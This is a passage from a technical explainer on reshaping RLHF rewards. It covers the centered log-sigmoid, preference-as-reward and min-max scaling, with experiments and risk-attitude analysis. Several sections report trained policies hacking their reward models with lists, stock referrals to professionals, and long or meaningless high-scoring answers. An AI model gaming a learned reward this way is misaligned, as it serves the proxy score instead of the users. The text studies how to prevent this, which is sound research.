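Ranking policies by average reward can't produce such a circle, but the ranking then depends on the size of the rewards again. Raising the reward of 9 to 12 would put {2, 4, 9} ahead on average without changing the result of any comparison. Zhang and Ranganath describe another option, a game in which the opponent also trains to win. In this example, an even mixture of the three policies solves the game, because each of them beats the mixture exactly half the time.

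## What does a log-sigmoid or sigmoid of the centered reward do?

Quantiles bound the reward by discarding its sizes. Wang and colleagues keep the sizes but make further gains count for less once a response is good enough. They subtract a reference reward r_ref(x), such as the reward of a chosen response to the same prompt, and take the log-sigmoid of the difference:

transformed reward = log sigmoid( r(x,y) − r_ref(x) ).

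They derive this formula from a definition of what training should achieve.

### From "good enough" to a log-sigmoid

Choose a reference response to each prompt, and call a response y good if an annotator prefers it to the reference. Annotators disagree, so y is good only with some probability, which the Bradley–Terry model supplies:

P(good | x,y) = sigmoid( r(x,y) − r_ref(x) ).

The goal is a policy that writes what the base policy would write, given that the response turns out to be good. By Bayes' rule, the probability of y under this policy is proportional to

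π₀(y|x) · P(good | x,y).

We could sample from this policy without any training. We would draw a response from the base policy, ask a random annotator to compare it with the reference, and start again if the annotator preferred the reference.

In the three-response example, A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 3. If B is the reference, their probabilities of being good are 27%, 50% and 88%. The new policy returns them 29%, 33% and 38% of the time, a mild change from the base policy's 50%, 30% and 20%. A fresh annotator would prefer the new policy's response to the reference 58% of the time, compared with 46% for the base policy.

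To control how far the policy moves, Wang and colleagues raise the probability of being good to the power 1/β:

π_target(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · P(good | x,y)^(1/β).

With β = 0.1, this is equivalent to keeping a response only if ten independent annotators all prefer it to the reference.

The last step matches this target to the solution of the KL-penalized problem, which is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(reward/β). The two agree if exp(reward) equals P(good | x,y), so the reward must be log P(good | x,y), the log-sigmoid of the centered reward.

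A response is "good" here if an annotator prefers it to the reference, no matter by how much, so the transformed reward can never exceed log 1 = 0. The curve is gradual because annotators disagree. If we instead called a response good whenever its reward exceeded r_ref(x), P(good | x,y) would be 0 or 1 for every response. With r_ref(x) at the 85th percentile, the target would then be a quantilizer that keeps the top 15% of responses, whatever the value of β.

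The exact curve also depends on the Bradley–Terry model. Under Thurstone's model, the Gaussian cumulative distribution would replace the sigmoid. The derivation assumes that the learned rewards predict annotators' choices correctly and that training reaches the exact optimum.

Wang and colleagues also consider data in which people label single responses as good or bad. A classifier trained on such labels outputs the log-odds that a response is good, so the log-sigmoid of that output is already the right reward. Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards for the same prompt, so rewards learned from them need a reference.

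### What the curve does to the odds

Wang and colleagues give the example of two responses that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. With raw rewards and β = 1, optimization multiplies the probability of the second response relative to the first by about 10, because odds of 999 to 1 are about ten times odds of 99 to 1. With the transformed reward, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward can reliably distinguish two such responses.

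Their experiments used much smaller values of β, where the contrast is far greater. At the weakest penalties they used for helpfulness, the factor would be about 250 billion for raw rewards (β of about 0.088) and about 1.6 for transformed ones (β of about 0.020).

The slope of the log-sigmoid of the centered reward is sigmoid(r_ref(x) − r(x,y)), the probability that an annotator prefers the reference to the response. This slope is 0.95 three points below the reference, 0.5 at the reference, and 0.05 three points above it. An extra point of raw reward therefore counts almost in full when a response is far below the reference, so training focuses on improving poor responses, which still have much to gain.

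With the log-sigmoid, optimization can multiply a response's odds against the reference response by at most 2^(1/β), however high its reward. This limit is 2 at β = 1 and 1,024 at β = 0.1, so a small β still allows large changes. There is no limit on how far the odds can fall for responses with rewards below the reference, because the log-sigmoid decreases without bound and almost linearly there.

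### Where to put the reference

The table shows the optimal policy in the three-response example at β = 1 for three reference rewards. The last column repeats the calculation for C after its reward rises from 3 to 10.

| Reference reward | A | B | C | C after the stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 (too low) | 49.9% | 30.1% | 20.1% | 20.1% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 32.6% | 38.2% | 41.3% |
| 8 (too high) | 9.4% | 15.4% | 75.2% | 99.8% |
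| Raw reward | 9.4% | 15.3% | 75.3% | 99.97% |

If the reference is too low, every response counts as good, so the transformed rewards hardly differ and the policy stays near the base policy. If the reference is too high, every response lies on the straight part of the curve, so the transformation only subtracts a constant and gives the same result as raw rewards. With a reference of 1, the stretch changes C's probability by only three percentage points. The method is still cardinal but much less sensitive to the size of very high rewards.

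Wang and colleagues advise choosing a reference that represents a good response, is within the policy's reach and lies where the reward model still makes meaningful predictions. Their default is the 85th percentile of the base policy's rewards for the prompt. To estimate it, they scored 64 responses to each prompt and trained two models to predict the mean and standard deviation of the rewards. If the rewards are assumed to be normally distributed, the 85th percentile is about one standard deviation above the mean. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference, since a refusal is harmless enough.

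### Comparing policies at equal KL divergence

To test the transformation, Wang and colleagues used PPO to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on Anthropic's dialogue data, which contains about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. For each property, they used half of the data to train a 220-million-parameter T5 reward model and took prompts for PPO from the other half. Each run lasted 20,000 steps, enough for training to converge.

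They varied β separately for raw and transformed rewards, which let them compare policies at similar KL divergences. The transformation shrinks the differences between rewards, so at the same β it keeps the policy closer to the base policy. If they had used the same β for both, the transformed reward might have looked safer only because it had moved the policy less.

Two other models judged the results. One was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data. Under this model, a response won if it scored higher than 85% of the base policy's responses for helpfulness, or 95% for harmlessness. The other was a medium-sized PaLM 2 model that compared responses directly with the base policy's. According to both judges, the transformed reward gave a higher win rate than the raw reward at every KL divergence, for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

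The first measure favors the transformation somewhat, because the threshold for helpfulness is the same percentile that training targets. But the direct comparisons don't have this problem, and Wang and colleagues report that other percentiles gave consistent results.

At roughly equal divergence, the transformed-reward policy's responses also varied less in reward. Fewer had very low rewards, which suggests that training neglected fewer prompts, and fewer had very high rewards, which are more likely to come from exploiting the reward model.

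Wang and colleagues looked for this exploitation directly by counting how often policies used two shortcuts. Policies trained on the raw helpfulness reward often formatted answers as lists, and those trained on the raw harmlessness reward often told users to see a doctor, therapist or other professional. Both were much less common with the transformed reward. However, they identified the second shortcut by analyzing responses from a raw-reward policy, so they could have missed shortcuts that only the transformed reward encourages.

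### Centering and bending work only together

In an ablation on the helpfulness task, Wang and colleagues applied each part of the transformation separately. Subtracting the reference reward without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as the theory predicts, because the subtraction doesn't change the KL-penalized optimum.

Applying the log-sigmoid without centering did worse than using the raw reward. Without centering, the reference reward is effectively 0 for every prompt. The comparisons don't determine each prompt's offset, so this reference can be far too low for one prompt and far too high for another.

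*SHIFT* (2026) found a similar problem when training video generators with rewards from classifiers. An uncentered sigmoid pushed most scores close to 0 or 1, so the rewards within a group hardly differed and training stalled. The method instead uses the classifiers' raw outputs and clips the advantages. A log-sigmoid might have avoided the problem for low scores, since it flattens only for high ones.

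### Adding rewards as a logical AND

The transformation also gives a meaning to the sum of several rewards. Suppose a response should be both helpful and harmless, and each property has its own reward model and reference. If the two judgements are independent, the probability that the response is good on both counts is the product of the two probabilities. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

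log P(good on both) = log sigmoid(r₁ − r₁,ref) + log sigmoid(r₂ − r₂,ref).

Wang and colleagues compare two responses on two properties. The first beats the reference 90% of the time on each property, while the second does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. After subtracting the reference rewards, each response's raw rewards sum to 4.39, so optimization at β = 1 leaves the odds between the two responses unchanged. With transformed rewards, the responses' probabilities of being good on both properties are 0.81 and 0.45, so optimization raises the odds of the first response over the second by a factor of 1.8.

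Independence means that, for a given prompt and response, the verdict on helpfulness gives no information about the verdict on harmlessness. Helpfulness and harmlessness can still be correlated across responses. Even without independence, the factor in this example would be between 1.78 and 2.05. The assumption matters more for middling responses. If a response beats the reference half the time on each property, it could beat it on both anywhere from 0% to 50% of the time, but the sum always corresponds to 25%.

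The developer still has to decide how to trade off one property against the other, but does so by setting the references instead of weights. A lower reference for harmlessness makes the harmlessness reward level off sooner, so more of the optimization goes toward helpfulness.

With a single reward, the log-sigmoid preserves the order of the responses, so best-of-n picks the same winner. With two rewards, it can change the order of the sums. In the example, the raw sums are equal, but the transformed sums are −0.21 for the balanced response and −0.81 for the other, so best-of-n would pick the balanced one.

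Wang and colleagues tested this with up to 191 draws per prompt. They used the base policy's median on each property as the reference, and counted a response as a win if it exceeded both medians. The transformed sum won clearly more often than the raw sum, even when the raw sum used the best of the nine weightings they tried. Best-of-n involves no training, so this gain came from ranking the responses differently.

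The transformed sum also did better with PPO, again compared across KL divergences. At low divergence, where there was little overoptimization, the gain probably came from balancing the two properties. The gap was much wider at high divergence because the raw sum's win rate fell while the transformed sum's held up.

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, tested a similar idea with a curve from economics. Below a threshold, their harmlessness reward falls twice as steeply as the original, and above it the reward grows only logarithmically. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the sum of this reward and an untransformed helpfulness reward, and compared it with a model trained on the sum of the two untransformed rewards. With a larger Gemma model as the judge, the first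 model's responses won 75% of the decided comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness.

Removing the flattening above the threshold lowered harmlessness and raised helpfulness, both modestly. Removing the steeper slope below it greatly reduced helpfulness, because the model often avoided answering. Most of the benefit in this experiment therefore came from penalizing bad responses more, rather than from limiting the reward for good ones. The threshold was 0 for every prompt, which worsened results in Wang and colleagues' ablation, so the importance of centering may depend on the reward model. The only baseline was an equally weighted sum, and different weights might have achieved some of the same gain.

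### Using the probability itself

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, which they have since revised, drop the logarithm. Their method, preference as reward (PAR), uses

sigmoid( r(x,y) − r_ref(x) ),

averaged over several reference responses from the base policy. A response's reward is therefore the predicted probability that an annotator prefers it to a response from the base policy. This is the same reward that IPO uses, estimated from samples and maximized by reinforcement learning. A single reference gives the right value on average, which may be why one reference worked about as well as ten.

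Fu and colleagues chose this curve because they think the reward should be bounded and should rise quickly at first, then level off. A policy starts out writing responses like the references, so its centered rewards begin near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. In their tests, other S-shaped curves also gave higher win rates with centering than without it. When they shifted one curve three points to the right, the policy improved slowly at first and later overoptimized the reward. A reference reward that is too high is therefore worse for a sigmoid than for a log-sigmoid, because the log-sigmoid then behaves like the raw reward, while the sigmoid gives the policy almost nothing to learn from.

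Above the reference, the two curves are almost the same apart from a constant. Raising the centered reward from 5 to 8 adds 0.006 to either. They differ mainly below the reference, where the sigmoid levels off at 0 and the log-sigmoid keeps falling.

Fu and colleagues compared several rewards by training Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 prompts. The table shows the results after one pass through the data. DeepSeek-V3 compared each policy's responses with the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, and rated the policy's responses from 0 to 10 on MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations.

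| Reward | Win rate, corrected for length | MT-Bench score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 4.56 | 899 |
| Raw | 0.1% | 1.93 | 2,008 |
| Mean and standard deviation scaling | 0.03% | 1.51 | 3,183 |
| Clipped | 0.0% | 1.26 | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid, centered | 47.6% | 4.82 | 1,556 |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% | 4.88 | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 | 1,207 |

When the policy was trained on the raw reward, that reward kept rising while the win rate fell. The policy wrote long answers that missed the question, or strings of impressive words that made no sense. PAR avoided this. Its win rate stayed high during a second pass through the data, while the win rate with min-max scaling declined.

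These figures describe the end of training, but Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint. Its main benefit is that the policy stays good for longer, so a developer doesn't have to choose the stopping point as carefully.

### Why did the log-sigmoid do worse than in the first paper?

In both papers, the log-sigmoid did much better than the raw reward. The papers differ on whether it avoids overoptimization. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, the log-sigmoid policy barely matched the starting model on length-corrected win rate, the least favorable of their measures. Without the correction, it won 53.8% of the time, and its MT-Bench score was close to that of min-max scaling.

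An important difference between the papers is how they handled the KL penalty. Wang and colleagues retuned β and compared policies at equal divergence, while Fu and colleagues gave every method a β of 0.005 and compared policies after equal amounts of training. In Wang and colleagues' helpfulness experiments, the smallest β was about four times that value with the transformed reward and about eighteen times that value with the raw one. These ratios are only rough because the reward models may have different scales, but the penalty on the raw reward was probably much weaker in Fu and colleagues' experiment.

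The same β also restrains the policy more under some rewards than others. At the reference, PAR's slope is 0.25, so a small rise in raw reward counts for only a quarter of its size against the penalty. The log-sigmoid used the 85th percentile as its reference. If the base policy's rewards for a prompt have a standard deviation of 1, the log-sigmoid's slope at the average response is about 0.74, three times PAR's. The log-sigmoid policy therefore started with a weaker effective penalty, and its reward levelled off later. The experiment changed both the curve and the reference, so it doesn't show that a sigmoid is better than a log-sigmoid with the same reference.

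The two scaling methods are the clearest evidence that the shape of the curve isn't all that matters. Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest reward seen so far and divides by the range between the lowest and the highest. At any moment this is an affine transformation, so it doesn't bend the rewards, yet it did almost as well as PAR. Scaling by the running mean and standard deviation is also affine at any moment, but it failed as badly as the raw reward.

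These two methods differ mostly in the size of the divisor. If rewards followed a normal distribution, the range of 33,000 of them would be about eight standard deviations. Min-max scaling would then make the rewards about eight times smaller than dividing by the standard deviation would, which has the same effect on the optimum as an eightfold increase in β. Smaller rewards change the balance between reward and penalty, and the values the critic must predict. They don't necessarily make the steps smaller, because Fu and colleagues' version of PPO normalizes the advantages in each batch.

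Another of their experiments supports this explanation. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 with the raw reward lowered the learned reward and improved the win rate. Capping the raw reward at a fixed value had a similar effect. The clipping method in the table instead limited rewards to within one standard deviation of a running mean, so its ceiling could rise with the policy's rewards.

However, a stronger penalty doesn't explain why PAR held up better than min-max scaling in the second pass. PAR's slope falls as rewards rise, to 0.10 at two points above the reference and 0.018 at four, so its effective penalty grows as overoptimization becomes more likely. Under min-max scaling, the effective penalty grows only when a new extreme widens the range.

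Fu and colleagues also found a reason to discount high rewards. They compared the preference probability predicted by the reward model with the win rate as judged by DeepSeek-V3. The two rose together until the predicted probability reached about 0.8, which corresponds to a centered reward of 1.4, and the relationship weakened after that. Under PAR, a policy can still go past this point, but it gains at most another 0.2 of reward by doing so, whereas the raw reward has no upper limit.

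### Does the benefit come from the critic?

Fu and colleagues attribute much of PAR's benefit to steadier training of PPO's critic. The critic is trained to minimize a squared error, which is harder when rewards are large and variable. Bad predictions then lead to bad advantage estimates and overly aggressive updates. Fu and colleagues show that the critic's loss was lower and steadier with PAR than with the raw reward.

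This is weaker evidence than it seems, because squared error depends on the units. Dividing all rewards by 10 would cut the loss a hundredfold even if the predictions were no better in relative terms. Their theorem about variance adds little support, because it only bounds the variance of the returns by 1/(1−γ)², where γ is the discount per token, and this bound is a million with their γ of 0.999.

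Fu and colleagues' comparison of training algorithms is more informative. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, they trained four models with PPO and A2C, which use critics, and with GRPO, which doesn't. GPT-5-nano judged the responses against those of the starting model. To check this judge, two authors labelled 200 comparisons for one PAR policy and got win rates of 70.0% and 71.5%, compared with the judge's 68.5%.

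With PPO, training on the raw reward broke down for both Gemma2 models and for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the learned reward first rose without any benefit, then collapsed, and the win rate fell to zero. Only the first stage is overoptimization. The later collapse points to unstable training, because the policy was no longer increasing even the learned reward. PAR prevented both problems. With A2C, the smaller Gemma model ended with a win rate of 40% on the raw reward and about 74% with PAR.

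The effect was smaller with GRPO. The smaller Gemma model was stable with either reward, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model did slightly better with the raw reward (84% compared with 81%). This fits the explanations based on the critic and on the KL penalty equally well. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in each group, so making all rewards smaller doesn't strengthen its KL penalty, and the sigmoid only changes the ratios between reward gaps.

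Neither explanation fully accounts for the Llama model's results. With GRPO and the raw reward, its win rate fell from about 68% to 52% while the learned reward kept rising, even though GRPO has no critic to destabilize. PAR reduced the drop, but the win rate still ended at 62%. With A2C, which has a critic, the same model showed no clear overoptimization. The policy's learning rate was twenty times higher with GRPO, so the model may have moved further from its starting point.

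The evidence at equal KL divergence therefore comes mainly from Wang and colleagues. Balashankar and colleagues add some support. Their quantile reward, which is also bounded and specific to each prompt, beat the raw reward at a given divergence on the same helpfulness and harmlessness data. But they didn't test a log-sigmoid, and the two papers share several authors.

No independent study seems to have compared the log-sigmoid, PAR and min-max scaling at equal divergence yet. Such a study would need to vary β separately for each reward, including the raw one, and use the same reference for the log-sigmoid and the sigmoid. Running it with and without a critic would show how much of PAR's lead remains once the penalties match.

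## What attitude to risk does a transformation imply?

A nonlinear transformation of the rewards also affects whether training favors a dependable response or a gamble between a poor one and an excellent one. Economists study the same kind of choice when they value lotteries, and their tools show how the log-sigmoid and the sigmoid differ.

### A policy as a lottery

A policy is a lottery in which the user draws one response and the prize is its reward. Expected utility theory ranks lotteries by the average of U(r), where the utility function U gives the worth of a prize r. Training on a transformed reward ranks policies the same way, with the transformation as U.

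The earlier example compared always returning B with returning A and C half the time each. With raw rewards, the mixture's average of 1.5 beats B's 1. With the log-sigmoid and a reference reward of 1, A, B and C are worth −1.313, −0.693 and −0.127. The mixture averages −0.720, so always returning B is better, although the order of the three responses hasn't changed.

Jensen's inequality explains the reversal. The slope of a concave function falls as r rises, so its graph lies above any straight line that joins two of its points. The mixture's average utility lies on such a line, which puts it below the utility of the mixture's average reward:

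average of U(r) ≤ U(average of r).

For a convex function, whose slope rises, the inequality is reversed. Maura-Rivero and colleagues, who took their transformation from economics, use the standard terms, calling concave utility risk-averse, convex utility risk-seeking and linear utility risk-neutral.

The attitude to risk matters only if something, such as a KL penalty, stops the policy from always giving the best response. Without such a constraint, utilities that rank responses in the same order have the same best policies, as *The Sign Estimator* (2025) notes.

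The transformation must also apply to the reward for the whole response. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that no step-by-step reward that depends only on the current situation can reproduce any of the standard risk-averse utility functions. The utility of a total isn't the sum of the utilities of its parts, and whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much reward has already accumulated. A reward model that scores only complete responses avoids this problem.

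### Certainty equivalents

The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure reward worth as much as the lottery. Under the log-sigmoid, the even mixture of A and C has a certainty equivalent of 0.95, just below B's reward of 1. If C's reward rises from 3 to 10, the mixture's average reward rises to 5, but its certainty equivalent rises only to 1.07. Raising C's reward further would barely change it, because the log-sigmoid has almost reached its ceiling.

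The table gives the certainty equivalent of the original mixture for three reference rewards.

| Transformation | Reference −5 | Reference 1 | Reference 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.65 | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| Sigmoid | 0.65 | 1.30 | 2.35 |

When both responses are far above the reference, the log-sigmoid and the sigmoid penalize the gamble equally. When both are far below it, the log-sigmoid is risk-neutral, while the sigmoid values the gamble at far more than its average reward.

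### The Arrow–Pratt coefficient

The Arrow–Pratt coefficient measures this attitude at a single reward level. Take a lottery with mean m and a small variance s². Its average utility is about U(m) + ½·U″(m)·s². A sure reward of m − d has a utility of about U(m) − d·U′(m). The two are equal when

d = ½ · (−U″(m)/U′(m)) · s².

The coefficient −U″/U′ shows how much average reward a risk-averse chooser would give up, per unit of variance, to avoid a gamble. It is negative for a risk-seeking chooser, who would give up average reward to keep the gamble. Adding a constant to U or multiplying U by a positive number does not change the coefficient.

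Let z be the reward minus the reference reward. The log-sigmoid has the slope 1 − sigmoid(z), whose own slope is −sigmoid(z)·(1 − sigmoid(z)). Dividing and changing the sign gives

log-sigmoid: −U″/U′ = sigmoid(z).

The sigmoid has the slope sigmoid(z)·(1 − sigmoid(z)), and the same steps give

sigmoid: −U″/U′ = 2·sigmoid(z) − 1 = tanh(z/2).

| z | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.01 | −0.99 |
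| −1 | 0.27 | −0.46 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The log-sigmoid is never risk-seeking. Its coefficient of risk aversion rises from 0 far below the reference to 1 far above it. At a coefficient of 1, the aversion is so strong that no gain can make up for an even chance of losing more than 0.69 points. When two responses differ by 0.69 points, two thirds of annotators would prefer the better one. The sigmoid is risk-seeking below the reference and risk-averse above it.

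Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested a transformation that, with their settings, equals log(r + 1) above the threshold of 0, so its coefficient there is 1/(r + 1). Risk aversion is strongest just above the threshold and fades as rewards rise, whereas under the log-sigmoid it grows. Below the threshold the curve is straight and therefore risk-neutral, but its slope halves at the threshold, which penalizes any gamble with outcomes on both sides.

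Replacing rewards with quantiles also implies an attitude to risk. If the base policy's rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance s², the quantile reward has a risk-aversion coefficient of (r − m)/s² at reward r. It is therefore risk-seeking below m and risk-averse above it, like a sigmoid centered on m.

### Prompts the model answers badly

Suppose every response to a prompt scores 5 points below the reference. Training could raise every score by 1 point, or it could produce a response as good as the reference 5% of the time and leave the rest unchanged. The first change brings the average centered reward to −4 and the second to −4.75. The average log-sigmoid is higher for the steady improvement (−4.02 compared with −4.79), but the average sigmoid is higher for the gamble (0.031 compared with 0.018).

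The gamble makes sense if poor responses are all equally useless, as with programs that don't run. The steady improvement is better if a slightly less harmful answer is worth having. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes a similar S-shaped curve from prospect theory, in which people typically avoid risk on gains and seek it on losses. The resemblance isn't an argument for the sigmoid, because prospect theory describes how people choose rather than how they should.

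The sigmoid and log-sigmoid differ in slope as well as curvature on such prompts. Five points below the reference, the log-sigmoid is about 150 times as steep. With the sigmoid, these prompts therefore contribute very little to the shared update, so the policy may never learn to take the gamble.

How often this happens depends on where the reference comes from. PAR, Fu and colleagues' sigmoid method, takes its references from the base policy, so centered rewards start near zero, where the sigmoid is risk-neutral, even for prompts that the model answers badly. Rewards far below the reference are more likely when the reference comes from outside the policy, such as a human-written answer or the refusals that Wang and colleagues used for harmlessness.

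### Inside or outside the average

So far the transformation has applied to each reward before averaging. A developer can also average the rewards for each prompt first and transform the result. For one prompt, the two objectives are

inside: average of U(r), outside: h(average of r).

With a single prompt and no KL penalty, applying an increasing h to the average reward does not change which policy is better, because it preserves the order of the averages. With a penalty, h changes how far the policy moves, as a different β would. A transformation outside the average therefore implies no attitude to spread in reward among the responses to a prompt. When the objective averages over several prompts, however, a concave h gives more weight to gains on prompts with low average rewards.

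Take two equally common prompts and use the square root, which is concave, in both positions.

| Policy | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 every time on both prompts | 1 | 1 |
| Reward 0 or 2 with equal chance on both prompts | 0.71 | 1 |
| Always 0 on one prompt, always 2 on the other | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The outside version penalizes only inequality between prompts. The inside version penalizes the spread of rewards within each prompt and, when averaged over prompts whose rewards share a scale, also penalizes inequality between them. If each prompt has its own offset or reference, the comparison between prompts depends on where the developer sets each prompt's zero.

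### Right-or-wrong rewards leave no room for risk

*Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss* (2025) illustrates risk aversion with a choice between a sure return of 0 and an even chance of 1 or −1. This example requires three possible returns, because when rewards are only 0 or 1, no sure reward lies between them.

When rewards can only be 0 or 1, any transformation U of them is affine, since two points always lie on a straight line. The average of U(r) is then U(0) + (U(1) − U(0))·p, where p is the success probability, so every increasing U ranks policies by p alone. The variance of the rewards is p(1−p), so two policies with the same average reward on a prompt also have the same spread, and attitude to risk can't favor one over the other.

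Some researchers nevertheless use the language of risk for right-or-wrong tasks. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CurveRL*, describe REINFORCE, GRPO and the maximization of log p as points on "a continuum of risk preference." To connect them, they use exponential utility, whose certainty equivalent is

(1/λ) · log( average of exp(λ·r) ),

where λ is the risk parameter. Its Arrow–Pratt coefficient is −λ at every reward, so a positive λ is risk-seeking. But this formula has an exponential inside the average and a logarithm outside it. With 0/1 rewards, the exponential is affine and the formula becomes

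(1/λ) · log( 1 + p·(e^λ − 1) ).

This is an h(p) objective, and for a positive λ it is concave in p, so the risk-seeking formula is averse to inequality in success probability between prompts. At λ = 1, a gain in p counts 1.8 times as much on a prompt with a 1% success probability as on one with 50%. At λ = 5 it counts 30 times as much, and as λ grows the ratio approaches 50, its value for log p. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains on this objective and also finds that a larger λ shifts weight towards harder prompts.

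If we treat the prompt as the random draw and its success probability as the prize, a concave h is risk-averse. The logarithm is concave, but Sun, Zhao and colleagues call it risk-seeking in their method because it emphasizes hard prompts. GRPO doesn't belong to the exponential family, because its arcsine function is concave for success probabilities below 50% and convex above, while each member of the family is concave, convex or straight over the whole range.

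The label does not affect how well the method works. The method applies the logarithm to the quantile of a prompt's success probability among recent prompts. On five mathematics tests, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with it answered correctly 17.1% of the time, compared with 16.1% when trained with GRPO.

### The KL penalty and spread in the base policy

Exponential utility also appears in ordinary KL-penalized training, even when nobody transforms the reward. The penalized objective equals β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π*), so its best attainable value, reached when π = π*, is

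β · log( average of exp(r/β) over the base policy's responses ).

*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives the same expression from the general Donsker–Varadhan formula. The expression is the certainty equivalent of the base policy's lottery under exponential utility with λ = 1/β. Because the exponential is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that this certainty equivalent exceeds the base policy's average reward whenever the rewards vary.

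In the three-response example with β = 1, the best attainable value is 1.67, while the base policy's average reward is 0.9. The effect of spread is easier to see with two simpler base policies:

| β | Base policy always returns B | Base policy returns A or C equally often |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.61 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.36 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.93 |

Training can't improve the first policy, because moving to a response with a base probability of zero would incur an infinite penalty. The second can shift towards C, and its value approaches C's reward of 3 as β shrinks. For a large β, the value is about the average reward plus the variance divided by 2β. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) points out that such penalized objectives are also sensitive to all the higher moments, so a few very high rewards can raise the value by more than the variance term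 accounts for.

The preference for a wide spread of rewards applies only to the base policy. It arises because training can select among that policy's responses, much as a stock option is worth more when the share price varies widely. Of two trained policies with the same KL divergence from the base policy, the one with the higher average reward scores higher on the objective, however widely its rewards vary.

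If something shifts the probabilities toward lower rewards instead, the same formula becomes risk-averse. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi et al., 2025) presents the two cases as optimism and pessimism about how a system will behave. *DARC* (2026) applies the pessimistic case to language-model decoding and derives the worst-case value under a KL penalty, which in the notation used here is −β·log(average of exp(−r/β)). For an even mixture of A and C with β = 1, this value is 0.64, compared with 2.36 in the optimistic case.

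Combining the log-sigmoid with a KL penalty mixes the two attitudes. The best attainable value then depends on the base policy's average of sigmoid(z)^(1/β), whose Arrow–Pratt coefficient is

sigmoid(z) − (1 − sigmoid(z))/β.

This is negative until z reaches log(1/β), which is 2.3 points above the reference when β = 0.1. A wide spread of rewards under the base policy can therefore still help when the transformation is risk-averse, if the penalty is weak.

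Exponential utility also has a practical advantage. *Particle Value Functions* (2017) notes that it follows from requiring that adding a constant to every reward change the value by the same constant. A per-prompt offset therefore can't change how exponential utility ranks lotteries for a prompt. The log-sigmoid and the sigmoid lack this property, so their attitude to risk depends on the reference reward.

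### Is "risk" the right word?

All these coefficients measure curvature relative to the learned reward. A policy trained with the log-sigmoid is risk-averse about reward points. Calling it risk-averse about quality assumes that each additional point of learned reward improves a response by the same amount.

Suppose A, B and C are really worth 0, 1 and 1.5 to users, but the reward model gives them 0, 1 and 3. The mixture of A and C is then worth 0.75 on average, less than B. A risk-neutral developer would choose B, which also scores higher under the log-sigmoid, so the transformation would be correcting the reward scale.

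*Relative Risk Aversion*, a paper on human decision-making, argues that conventional measures of risk attitude confound how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another with how that person feels about taking risks. It separates the two by comparing the person's utility function with a second function that measures strength of preference.

Describing a transformation in terms of risk relies on the usual interpretation of the Bradley–Terry model, in which annotators add random biases to each response's underlying value. If the biases are equally large for every pair of responses, the reward is linear in this value and measured in units of the biases' size. A transformation that is concave in the reward is then also concave in the value, so the log-sigmoid sacrifices average quality for reliability.

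But the biases are unlikely to be equally large. When two responses differ only by a spelling mistake, annotators' tastes affect both almost equally and nearly cancel out, so the reward gap is large although little is at stake. Wang and colleagues similarly warn that Bradley–Terry rewards "don't automatically correspond to utilities." They present the log-sigmoid as a way to represent diminishing returns, and they derive it from the probability of a good response without mentioning risk.

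The implied attitude to risk also depends on the statistical model. In the earlier example, 90% of annotators prefer one response to a reference answer and 99.9% prefer another. A developer could always return the first response, or could gamble by returning the second 35% of the time and the reference otherwise. With the reference at zero, the Bradley–Terry model gives the first option 2.20 points and the gamble an average of 2.42, while Thurstone's Gaussian model gives them 1.28 and 1.08. Two developers who maximize average reward, one using each model, would make opposite choices from the same annotations, so at least one must be unknowingly departing from risk neutrality about value.

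The description "risk-averse in the learned reward" is therefore accurate, but "risk-averse about quality" needs evidence that pairwise choices don't supply. *The Relationship Between Risk Attitude and Strength of Preference* measured both traits in 253 farmers facing uncertain prices, in two consecutive years, and found them to be distinct. Researchers could collect similar evidence from annotators by asking whether the improvement from A to B matters more than the one from B to C, and separately whether they would rather have B for certain or an even chance of A or C. The first answer would test the reward scale, and the two together would show whether any aversion to risk remains once the scale is right.

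## When does it help to train for the best response rather than the average one?

Applying a log-sigmoid to the reward makes very high rewards count for less. Developers sometimes want them to count for more, because they plan to draw many responses and keep the best, so the policy only needs to write an excellent response occasionally. For example, a programmer with a good test suite may need only one program in a hundred to pass.

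Training on average reward can make the best of a model's responses worse. Jiang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with GRPO. Averaged over six tests, the share of problems it solved in a single try rose from 9.9% to 11.8%, but the share it solved at least once in 32 tries fell from 27.9% to 21.0%. They attribute the drop to the fact that a pretrained model already puts most of its probability on a few kinds of solution, and training on average reward concentrates it further instead of finding new kinds.

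### Measuring the best of k

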